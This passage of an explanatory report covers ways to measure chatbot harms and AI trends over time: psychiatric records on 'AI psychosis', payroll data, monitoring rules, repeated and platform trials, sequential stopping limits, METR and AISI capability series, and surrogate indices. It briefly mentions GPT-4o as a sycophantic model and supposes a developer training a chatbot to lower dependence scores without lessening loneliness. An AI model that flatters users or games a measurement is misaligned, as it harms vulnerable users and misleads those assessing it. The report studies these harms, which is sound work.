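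Companies know how many users they have, but users' readiness to report harm is harder to measure, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If readiness had risen by half instead of doubling, the rate of harm would be unchanged. If it had not risen at all, the rate would be up by 50%. A survey can help by asking people whether a chatbot has harmed them and, if so, whether they reported it.

Comparisons between products have the same problem. ChatGPT accounts for most of the Human Line Project's cases, but it has far more users than most of its rivals. Mills Rodrigo reports that ChatGPT has over 900 million weekly users, while estimates for Claude range from 18 to 30 million users. If the two were equally risky and their users equally likely to report a problem, ChatGPT would produce at least 30 times as many cases as Claude.

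### Psychiatric records

Health records cover people who never contacted a registry and include a clinician's judgement. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of psychiatric records in the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including common misspellings. Between September 2022 and June 2025, the region's psychiatric services saw 53,974 patients and wrote more than ten million notes. Only 181 of those notes, written about 126 patients, contained one of the terms.

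Two researchers read these notes independently and judged that 38 patients showed signs of possible harm. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to learn about their condition or for company.

The 38 patients make up 0.07% of everyone treated, but this is not an estimate of how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search could find only patients who brought the subject up or whose clinician asked. The number of matching notes rose over time, which may be partly because staff had read about the problem and started asking. The notes also can't show how these patients would have fared without a chatbot.

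*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The search covered December 2022 to April 2026 and found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Three raters classified 28 as having AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot, and 17 had used AI without apparent effect. Counting every keyword match as a case would have more than doubled the total.

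Seventeen of the 28 patients with AI psychosis were having their first psychotic episode. That could mean chatbots are most dangerous to people in the early stages of illness. Another possible explanation is that younger patients are more likely both to use chatbots and to be having a first episode. In most cases, the raters judged that AI had amplified an existing condition.

The researchers also point out that most of the cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. This is weak evidence against GPT-4o. The search covered about 17 months before the release and 23 months after it, so a constant rate would have put 56% of cases in the later period. Chatbot use and clinicians' awareness were also growing.

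Not every clinician has noticed more cases. John Torous, a Boston psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, said in *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) that he had expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but none came. His experience is compatible with the Vanderbilt figures, because 28 cases in 40 months is fewer than one a month at a large medical centre, and a single psychiatrist could easily miss them.

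Like single surveys, these records can't show whether chatbot use or symptoms came first. A psychiatrist quoted in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. Clinics could learn more by asking every new patient the same few questions about chatbot use. They could then calculate how common a given answer is among their new patients, and news coverage would have less influence on who gets asked.

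### Payroll records and young workers

Payroll records are updated faster than most health records because employers pay people every month. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the largest payroll company in the United States to compare employment in jobs whose tasks AI can do, such as software development and customer service, with employment in less exposed jobs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same jobs did not see a similar relative decline in employment.

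Remote work is a rival explanation. People can do many of the most exposed jobs from home, and companies with remote staff may hire fewer beginners because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Young workers would then lose jobs in the same occupations even if AI had no effect.

The economists tested this by leaving out jobs that people can do remotely, and the pattern remained, which counts against remote work as the whole explanation. But much of the work most exposed to AI is office work that people can do at home, so the test also drops many of the jobs of most interest. Researchers could also look at jobs that suit remote work but have little exposure to AI. If young people were doing worse in those jobs too, remote work would be a more likely cause.

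The series can be updated every month at little cost, which makes it a good early warning. It can't show whether a young programmer missed out on a job because of AI, and it does not cover freelancers outside the payroll system.

### Surveys

Surveys reach people who don't appear in the other sources. Someone who gave up a chatbot because it made her miserable stops appearing in the company's logs, and she may never see a doctor or file a report. A survey can also include people who have never used a chatbot, which gives researchers a comparison group, though not a randomised one.

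Published estimates of how many people use chatbots for their mental health vary widely. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites figures of roughly 25% to 50%, but some are shares of the general population in Germany and the UK and others are shares of chatbot users in the United States, so they can't be compared directly. Mills Rodrigo cites a panel in which 13.1% of people aged 13 to 21 had asked AI for mental health advice, including 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21. To show whether such a figure is rising, researchers need to repeat a cross-sectional survey with the same wording each time.

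### Practical problems that remain

In NIST AI 800-4, the report of the NIST workshops, Rao and colleagues describe several obstacles. One is that researchers often lack ground truth, meaning reliable labels to check a system's results against. Clinicians would have to supply the labels for a classifier of suicidal intent, and they may disagree. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

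Companies also know too little about who their users are. A workshop participant pointed out that the stakes differ if users are children or doctors. Asking users directly is difficult because most ignore pop-up surveys, and those who answer tend to be unhappy. Approval for studies can also be slow. One participant described waiting months for permission to run studies exempt from full ethical review.

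Some harms don't occur as distinct incidents. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who ask how a reporting system could record a harm that is spread across thousands of people and may not be visible in any one of them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are also hard to monitor because the developer has no conversation logs to analyse when people run them on their own computers.

Participants in the workshops also said it was often unclear what anyone was supposed to do once monitoring had found something unusual.

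### When a signal should lead to a study

Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes a partial solution proposed by Orben and Matias, in which scientists would keep a public list of possible harms, ranked by how bad each would be if real. They would add harms that the public reported, then re-rank or remove them as new evidence came in. Listing a harm would not confirm it, but researchers could use the list to decide what to study and to justify funding requests.

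A monitoring team also needs a rule for when to begin. A workable one has three parts:

1. Check whether the signal could come from the way the data were collected. For logs, have people read a sample of flagged conversations. For reports, adjust for the number of users and their readiness to report.
2. Look for the same harm in a second source with a different bias, provided that source could have detected it. Finding no trace of loneliness in hospital records means little, because lonely people rarely go to hospital for it.
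3. Start a study if the signal passes both checks. If the harm could be fatal or irreversible, start after the first check and look for a second source at the same time.

Imagine that five families report manic episodes soon after a company extends its chatbot's memory. The company's classifier now flags 1.18% of conversations for signs of mania, up from 1.09%. Clinicians read 500 flagged conversations from before the change and 500 from after it, and find 41 true cases in the first group and 76 in the second. The difference is too large to be chance, and it suggests the true rate has roughly doubled. Mania can be fatal, so the company should start a study now, while local psychiatric clinics begin asking every new patient about chatbot use.

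The study could switch off the extended memory for a random half of users and compare them with the rest. To detect a risk doubling from one in 1,000, as in the earlier example, it would need about 23,500 users in each group if clinicians could identify every true case. If the company relied only on its classifier, and each user contributed one conversation, flagged or not, false alarms would raise that number to about 220,000 per group.

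## Repeating studies as the systems change

If a company finds that extended memory doubles the risk of mania, it will probably redesign the feature, and researchers will then need to test the new design. A team that expects to repeat a study can do most of the fundraising, approvals and recruitment just once, so that each later round takes little longer than its follow-up period.

### Designing a study for repetition

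Suppose a team wants to rerun the three-week trial of sycophancy as chatbots change. Its protocol would specify how to assign people, what to measure and how to analyse the answers, but leave the model version blank. An ethics committee could approve the protocol once, with limits such as including only adult participants and chatbots already on the market. A version outside the approved limits, for example one with a romantic persona, would need new approval.

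The team can save more time with a standing pool of volunteers who have already given their details and agreed to receive invitations. It should avoid inviting the same people every time, because they may guess the purpose of the trial or still be affected by an earlier version. The US Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* describes a similar precaution. The bureau draws a new sample of businesses each year and then leaves those businesses out of later samples for at least a year.

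Every round needs the same core measures, with the same wording, order and timing. New questions should come after the core ones so that they can't influence the core answers.

The team also needs a rule for when to rerun the study on a new release. If the team decides case by case, it may test only the versions that have made headlines. Testing every release is rarely possible, even without human participants. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, needs at least one to two weeks to test a model on its software tasks and skips some releases, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

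A cheaper approach is to run an automated test of sycophancy on every version and repeat the trial only when the score has changed by a set amount since the last trial. The team could also repeat the trial when the company changes something the test might miss, such as memory, and at least once a year. The yearly trial would check whether the automated test still predicts the effect on people.

The rule should cover updates that keep the same name. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints (saved stages of training) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before.

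A repeated trial can easily appear to show a change when there is none. Suppose the first round has 390 people per group and finds that sycophancy lowers social satisfaction by 0.20 standard deviations, which is statistically significant. The next round, with a new version of the system, finds a drop of 0.10, which is not. These results don't show that the new version is safer. They differ by 0.10, with a margin of error of about 0.20, so the new version could be just as bad. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real halving of the effect, the team would need about 3,100 people per group in each round.

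### Keeping an old version as a bridge

The team would need far fewer people if it tested the old version again alongside the new one, because it could then compare the two directly within the same round. That takes about 1,600 people per version, or 3,200 in total, instead of about 12,500 across the four groups in two separate rounds. An old version kept in the study for this comparison is called a bridge.

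Companies may withdraw an old version with only a few months' notice. When the notice comes, the team should run one more round with both the old version and its replacement. METR (2026) did something similar when it expanded its set of test tasks in January. It ran the new tasks on two older OpenAI models before the models became unavailable, so it could include them in the new series.

If the old version is no longer available, researchers may still be able to link it to the new one through a version in between. If they compared version A with version B last year, and B with C this year, they can add the two differences to estimate the difference between A and C, although the uncertainty grows with each link. If each comparison has a margin of error of 0.10, the margin is about 0.14 after two links and 0.20 after four. A downloadable model avoids this problem because researchers can include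 it in every round.

When no version appears in both rounds, researchers should publish two separate series without connecting them. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks. Its long-run trend kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed substantial changes to the test software. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as before. Because both trends use the same numbers for their earliest points, this agreement is less reassuring than it would be if those models had been re-estimated.

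### The RECOVERY trial

Medical researchers have taken the idea of a reusable study further with platform trials. A platform trial is an ongoing trial in which researchers can add and drop experimental conditions under a single protocol. The University of Oxford coordinated one such trial, RECOVERY (Randomised Evaluation of COVID-19 Therapy), which tested treatments for patients in hospital.

The trial began recruiting nine days after the researchers submitted the protocol, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* gives the rest of the timetable. From 19 March 2020, doctors at 176 hospitals enrolled patients, and the trial randomly assigned them to usual care alone or usual care plus one of four drugs. By 8 June, 11,303 patients had joined. On 16 June the researchers announced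 that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. The process took 98 days from protocol submission to announcement, and the drug cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, as *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Oncology Care and Clinical Trials* notes.

RECOVERY was fast partly because the researchers kept the work of enrolling a patient to a minimum. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces this approach to ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments in the 1980s. In RECOVERY, hospital patients with a suspected or proven infection were eligible, and the local doctor judged which of the drugs were suitable. Doctors and patients knew who was getting which drug, so nobody had to prepare placebos. A national data platform also made it easier to find patients and collect results.

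Sharing one comparison group also reduced the number of patients needed. *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* reports a comparison of 2,104 patients on dexamethasone with 4,321 on usual care. Testing four drugs in separate trials, with 2,000 patients in each group, would need 16,000 patients. A platform trial with 2,000 patients on each drug and a shared comparison group of 4,000 would need 12,000, and each comparison would be more precise.

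The researchers could also drop treatments that did not work and reuse the same structure for new ones. Eleven days before the dexamethasone result, they had announced that hydroxychloroquine, a widely promoted malaria drug, did not help. *Dimethyl fumarate in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* describes a later comparison that needed only 27 of the 177 British hospital organisations on the platform. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* reports that, across six COVID-19 platform trials, researchers added about 50 treatment groups and closed more than half of them.

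### What AI research lacks

RECOVERY saved time at almost every stage except follow-up, which was already short. The researchers counted deaths within 28 days, which are hard to mistake and which health services record anyway. A platform trial of chatbots and loneliness would have to persuade people to answer surveys for a year, and the loneliest participants might stop answering.

Chatbots are also harder to study than COVID-19 treatments were. Doctors could enrol COVID-19 patients who came to hospitals, but people confide in chatbots at home, where outside researchers can't reach them without help from the company. A chatbot may change between one participant's first week and another's, whereas dexamethasone was the same drug in June as in March. Anyone in a no-chatbot group can also open a chatbot on her phone, while a patient on usual care could not take dexamethasone without a doctor.

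A company could overcome several of these obstacles. It can invite users on screen, assign them to different versions at random, and record exactly what each person used. Technology companies already test new designs this way, usually to see whether people click more or stay longer. To study loneliness, a company would have to survey the users months later, including those who had left, and publish the answers.

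If a new group of users started a year-long study every three months, the first result would still take a year, but another would arrive every three months after that.

### Why earlier controls mislead

In a platform trial that runs for years, the comparison group keeps growing. Comparing a newly added version with everyone in that group takes no extra work and makes the estimate look more precise, but it can mislead because the world may have changed since the earlier people took part.

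Suppose 30% of people in the no-chatbot group feel lonely at the end of a winter round. In summer, when people go out more, 24% of a new no-chatbot group feel lonely. The team also adds a new chatbot version to the summer round. This version has no effect on loneliness, so 24% of its users feel lonely too.

| Comparison group | Lonely in comparison group | Lonely with new version | Apparent effect |
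|---|---|---|---|
| Winter only | 30% | 24% | 6 points less lonely |
| Winter and summer, in equal numbers | 27% | 24% | 3 points less lonely |
| Summer only | 24% | 24% | None |

Only the summer comparison gives the right answer. Random assignment makes groups comparable when researchers assign people from the same population during the same period, but nobody randomly assigned people to winter or summer.

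The same mistake was possible in RECOVERY. Once doctors began giving dexamethasone routinely, patients on usual care were more likely to survive. A useless drug that entered the trial later would have looked effective if compared with patients from the spring of 2020. In AI research, the comparison group changes as people adopt the technology. A no-chatbot group in 2023 would have contained many people who had never used a chatbot, but a similar group today would include people who had just stopped using one every day.

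Researchers can still use data from earlier participants if they adjust for when people joined and at least one condition ran throughout. This assumes that changes over time affected every condition equally, which is doubtful if, for instance, chatbots help more in winter, when people are stuck indoors. It is safer to keep assigning people to the comparison group throughout the trial, and to compare users of the new version with those who joined that group at the same time.

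### Looking at the results before the end

RECOVERY's researchers analysed their data as it accumulated, which let them stop giving people ineffective drugs. A company testing a feature that might cause mania should do the same, because it would be wrong to wait for the planned end if harm were already clear. But each extra analysis increases the chance of a false positive.

With the usual 5% threshold, researchers who check the data on a harmless feature once have a 5% chance of finding an apparent effect. If they check five times, at equal intervals, and stop as soon as one result crosses the threshold, the chance is about 14%. With five separate studies, the chance that at least one suggests an effect is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). The chance is lower for five checks of one study because each check includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to be similar.

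Group-sequential limits solve this by making each look stricter, so that the chance of a false positive over all five is 5%. Two common versions carry the names of the statisticians who proposed them:

| Look | Pocock: stop if *p* is below | O'Brien–Fleming: stop if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

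Pocock's limits make it easier to stop early. The O'Brien–Fleming limits allow an early stop only for an overwhelming result, but leave the final threshold close to the usual 5%. For a harm that grows slowly, the O'Brien–Fleming limits usually make more sense, since there is little harm to detect in the early analyses. With either set of limits, a study that stops early tends to overestimate the effect, because researchers are more likely to stop when chance has pushed the estimate up.

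These limits assume that researchers choose the number and spacing of the looks in advance. Later versions are more flexible about timing, but a team monitoring a system with no planned end date may want to look at the data every day for years. That team needs a method that is valid at any stopping time.

One such method works like a series of fair bets. Suppose the company switches extended memory off for a random half of users, and clinicians confirm each case of mania. The company starts with a score of 1, then multiplies it by 1.2 for each case in the group with extended memory and by 0.8 for each case in the other group. If extended memory makes no difference, each case is equally likely to come from either group, so the average multiplier is 1 and the score does not tend to rise.

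A harmless feature therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching a score of 20. If the chance were 10%, someone who stopped at 20 would finish with an average score of at least 2 (0.10 × 20), which is impossible because the score starts at 1 and fair bets don't change its average. So the company can check after every case and stop whenever the score reaches 20.

If extended memory doubles the risk, two-thirds of cases will come from the group that has it, and the score will reach 20 after about 64 cases on average. Being able to look at the results at any time requires more cases. A company that looked only once, and likewise tested only for an increase in risk, would have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling with about 54 cases.

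### METR's trials of developer productivity

METR's research on programmers shows how a trial can become harder to repeat as people come to rely on AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers to work on software projects they knew well (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

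The developers expected AI to reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, but the trial was strong evidence that people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them can be badly wrong.

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these results alongside the original one:

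| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The results appear to show that AI went from slowing developers down to speeding them up in less than a year. METR thinks developers probably were faster with AI by early 2026, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much faster. The data are weak mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One wrote that he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

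A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back tasks on which it would help. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60, so the true saving is 20%. If she holds back 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI would help, the trial includes only ten of those and the 60 on which it makes no difference. The researchers would then find a saving of about 7%, however carefully they randomised the tasks she gave them.

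Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if the researchers had told them not to use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the time saved, which is plausible given which developers and tasks were missing. But developers reported that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. If the work they did with AI was worse, some of the time saved was not a gain in productivity.

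METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI, and recruited from a wider range of projects. The ten returning developers offer the closest comparison between the two studies, but the published 19% slowdown is for all 16 original participants, not just those ten. The developers who returned may also have been those who least minded working without AI.

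METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might persuade people to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop them from choosing which to submit, though the tasks would be less like their normal work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would also prevent people from picking tasks, but it would drive away more people who dislike working without AI and require more participants to detect the same effect.

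Trials of companion chatbots will probably face the same problem. The people most attached to a chatbot are the ones regulators worry about most, and they may be the least willing to spend a year without one. Researchers could recruit people who have not started using one, but they will become harder to find. A trial that compares two versions of a chatbot would be easier to repeat because nobody has to give up their chatbot, but it would show only which version is worse.

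### When the questions change

Researchers sometimes have to change what they measure, which can create a jump in the data that did not happen in the world. From September 2023 to October 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, so businesses that used AI only for marketing or accounting could also answer yes. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from about 10% to 17%.

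Real growth can explain only a little of the increase. The share had risen from about 7% in early 2025 to 10% by late that year, or roughly 0.4 percentage points a month. A federal shutdown interrupted data collection from 1 October to 13 November, just before the new question appeared, but two months of growth at that pace would have added less than one point. The bureau had selected its sample in July, so the change did not coincide with a new set of businesses.

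In several early papers, researchers mistook the old question's low figures for evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, according to the St. Louis Fed. The new series begins at a more realistic level, and the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts adoption at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. A chart that joined the two series would suggest that adoption had doubled in little more than six months.

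As with test questions for chatbots, researchers should use the old and new wordings side by side for a while, giving each to a random half of the sample. They can't reliably convert between the two using a ratio from another survey. In Europe, five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as for production, and the St. Louis Fed used this ratio to predict a rate of 34% for the United States in early 2025, twice the rate measured with the new question. The gap may be partly because the European survey lists eight specific AI technologies, which could remind firms of uses they would otherwise forget.

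METR's best-known series, which tracks the "time horizon" of AI systems, has had several breaks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In January 2026 METR increased its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and moved to different testing software. Under the new method, the estimated time horizon doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards, compared with every 165 days under the old one. Over a year, that is about sevenfold growth instead of less than fivefold.

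To find the source of the difference, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both sets of software. The results were fairly close for most models, so it attributed most of the change to the new tasks and to chance. On the new tasks, two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower than before, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher. Because GPT-4 is near the start of the trend and GPT-5 is near the end, these shifts made growth look faster even though the models themselves had not changed.

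In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. It could recalculate the older estimates because it had kept its earlier test results. METR (2026) also tried leaving out the publicly available tasks, which lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic said that it had not trained the model on these tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

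Some breaks are unavoidable because models become too capable for the existing test to measure. By May 2026, METR considered any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. In November it released another update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A model can therefore do well on the old tasks and poorly on some of the new ones, so a single trend line through both sets of results would be hard to interpret.

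An estimate of growth can also go out of date even when the method stays much the same. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months, and the UK government publicised that figure. By February 2026, AISI's estimate was 4.7 months. At the first rate, the tasks would be nearly three times as long after a year; at the second, almost six times as long. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI writes that it is unclear whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

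AISI keeps its results comparable by limiting every model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per task. Newer models benefit most from a larger allowance, so the limit increasingly understates what they can do. Without the limit, newer models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its more realistic simulated attacks, and finds that performance would probably still improve with more. The limited test is better for measuring the trend, but a government that needs to know what an attacker could do today should look at the simulated attacks.

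## Estimating long-term effects early

Even well-organised repeated trials take a year to produce their first result about a year of use. To get an estimate sooner, researchers can predict the late outcome from an early one, combine data from overlapping age groups, study events that have already happened, or simulate users. Each method replaces some of the waiting with an assumption, and rapid AI development makes all of these assumptions harder to defend.

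### Surrogate outcomes

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that researchers use to predict a later outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, may check whether a drug shrinks tumours instead of waiting to see who survives. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a way to combine several early measurements into one prediction. It has three steps:

1. Take an earlier study that followed people for the full period, and work out how the late outcome depended on their early measurements and starting characteristics.
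2. Run a short trial of the new treatment and take the same early measurements.
3. Predict each participant's late outcome from the relationship in the earlier study, then compare the average prediction in the two groups.

As a formula:

predicted effect = average of μ(*S*, *X*) in the treated group − average of μ(*S*, *X*) in the comparison group

A person's surrogate index, μ(*S*, *X*), is the average late outcome among people in the earlier study who had the same early measurements, *S*, and starting characteristics, *X*. If there is one early measurement and its relationship to the late outcome is linear, the predicted effect on the late outcome is the trial's effect on that measurement multiplied by the slope.

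Suppose a four-week trial finds that a new chatbot raises users' dependence by 0.4 points. In an earlier cohort (a group that researchers followed over time), each extra point of dependence at four weeks was associated with 0.5 points more loneliness at one year. The predicted effect on loneliness at one year is therefore 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 points, available 11 months before researchers could measure it directly.

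The prediction is correct only under three conditions. First, the groups in the short trial must not differ systematically except in treatment, which random assignment ensures. Second, the treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early measurements, and no hidden factor may influence both, a condition called surrogacy. Third, the relationship between early and late outcomes must be the same in the earlier study as in the trial, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

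Surrogacy would fail if the new chatbot also took up evenings that people used to spend with friends, without making them feel more dependent. If this added 0.3 points of loneliness, the true effect would be 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 points, and the method would capture only 40% of it. A larger trial would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Hidden factors can cause an error in the other direction. Shy people might become more dependent on a chatbot and also grow lonelier for unrelated reasons. If dependence itself caused only 0.2 of the 0.5 points, the effect through dependence would be 0.08 points instead of 0.2. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding leads to overestimates. It can even hide a reversal, where a change raises short-term engagement but lowers the number of people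 who stay.

### How AI strains the surrogate index

The earlier cohort will usually have used an older model version. If the new version remembers more about its users, each point of dependence might lead to 0.8 points of loneliness instead of 0.5, and the effect through dependence would be 0.32 points. The team could only find this out by following users of the new version for a year, which is the wait it was trying to avoid.

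People also keep using a chatbot after the early measurement, so it can affect them in months two to twelve in ways that a survey in week four could not have picked up. Surrogacy is more plausible for a treatment that ends before then, such as a training course, because its effects have had a chance to show up in the early results.

A third difficulty arises when developers try to improve the early measurement rather than the long-term outcome. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks on adverts may predict purchases well when the adverts are informative, but clickbait attracts clicks from people with no interest in buying. Similarly, a developer could train a chatbot to tell users that they don't need it, which might lower their scores on a dependence questionnaire without making them less lonely. Using several early measurements reduces this risk. For loneliness, these could include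 dependence, time with friends and how much effort people expect a conversation with a friend to take.

### Tests of the surrogate index

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme for welfare recipients. A randomised trial of 5,445 people in Riverside had found that the programme raised the average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside the late results from Riverside and tried to predict them, using data on 13,725 people in three other places to link early employment, earnings and welfare payments to later employment.

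| Early data used | Early effect carried forward | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With 18 months of data, the index came close to the true effect, while assuming that the early effect would last gave an estimate nearly twice the true effect. With three months of data, the index estimated about a sixth of the true effect and was less accurate than assuming that the early effect would last. The researchers knew that 18 months was enough only because they could check the estimate against the actual long-term results. They suggest building a public library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results, so that later teams know how much early data they need.

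The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. The comparability assumption failed a statistical test even with 18 months of data, although the error was small. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Eighteen months is a small part of nine years, but at the recent pace the leading AI model would change about 11 times in those 18 months.

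Technology companies face a similar problem because they run short experiments but care about whether customers stay. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts thought it was often hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, which is the early effect on the outcome of interest. Researchers at Netflix looked back at 200 experiments and found that the two-week results would have led to the same decision as the two-month results in 95% of cases.

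This is more encouraging than the job-training result, but two months is short, and a company can make the right decision even if it estimates the size of an effect poorly. The outcomes were also commercial. How much someone watches this week is a good guide to their viewing next month, but probably a much poorer guide to whether they will be lonely next year.

Early effects sometimes reverse. Facebook turned off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study involving AI and cancer specialists, in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. A hospital that used early productivity as its surrogate would have expected only a benefit.

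Some of the workshop's other conclusions suggest that the method will be hard to apply to AI. The experts expected simple surrogates to do poorly for new products and for radical changes to existing ones. They also pointed out that companies tend to stop experiments early when the results are very bad, so few long experiments include harmful designs. Long trials of chatbots will also include few harmful designs, since researchers have to stop a trial that is clearly hurting people. A surrogate index may therefore be least reliable for the most harmful products.

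Surrogates are more trustworthy when little has changed since the data behind them were collected. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from the observed effect on 18-month revenue. A chatbot company could reasonably use an index to compare two minor variants of a product whose users it had already followed for a year, but it should be much more cautious after adding voice or long-term memory.

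### Overlapping age groups

To learn how AI affects children as they grow up, researchers could follow 11-year-olds for six years, until they are 17. They could instead recruit children aged 11, 13 and 15 and follow all three groups for two years. The groups would cover ages 11 to 13, 13 to 15 and 15 to 17, which together make up the full six-year span.

This assumes that the groups would develop alike, so that today's 13-year-olds can show what today's 11-year-olds will be like in two years. That is nearly true for height but doubtful for AI, because children of different ages met it at different stages of life. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a child who is 15 in late 2026 was about 11, and a child who is 11 now was about seven. The joined-up curve would start with children who could have met chatbots at seven and end with children who could not have met them before 11, a history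 no real child has. If early contact matters, the curve could miss its effect on children who grow up with AI from the age of seven.

The overlaps give researchers a way to check. These are invented scores for reliance on chatbots:

| Group | Score in 2026 | Score in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 11, then 13 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Aged 13, then 15 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Aged 15, then 17 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

The three groups' scores don't form one continuous curve from age 11 to 17. Each group's score rises by one point in two years, so the three changes together suggest a rise of three points. But 13-year-olds score 2.4 in 2026 and 3.0 in 2028, and 15-year-olds show the same gap.

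Two explanations fit the table exactly. Perhaps children who met AI earlier rely on it more at every age, and each child's reliance rises by three points by age 17. Or perhaps newer chatbots added 0.6 points to everyone's score between 2026 and 2028, and growing up added only 0.4 points every two years. In that case, age accounts for 1.2 points of the rise over the six years, and the rest depends on what companies release. Recruiting a new group of 11-year-olds in 2028 would not show which explanation is right, because both predict that the group would score 2.6.

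Researchers need to measure the causes directly. They can ask when each child first used a chatbot and how often, and compare children of the same age who started at different times. This reintroduces confounding, since parents who allow chatbots at seven may differ in other ways from those who wait. A dated record of model changes would also help researchers see whether scores rose after particular updates.

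The design works best for questions about age itself, such as whether 12-year-olds respond to a flattering chatbot differently from 16-year-olds. It is much weaker for studying the effects of growing up with AI. If the team can keep following the youngest group until 2032, it can measure the error in the joined-up curve.

### Natural experiments

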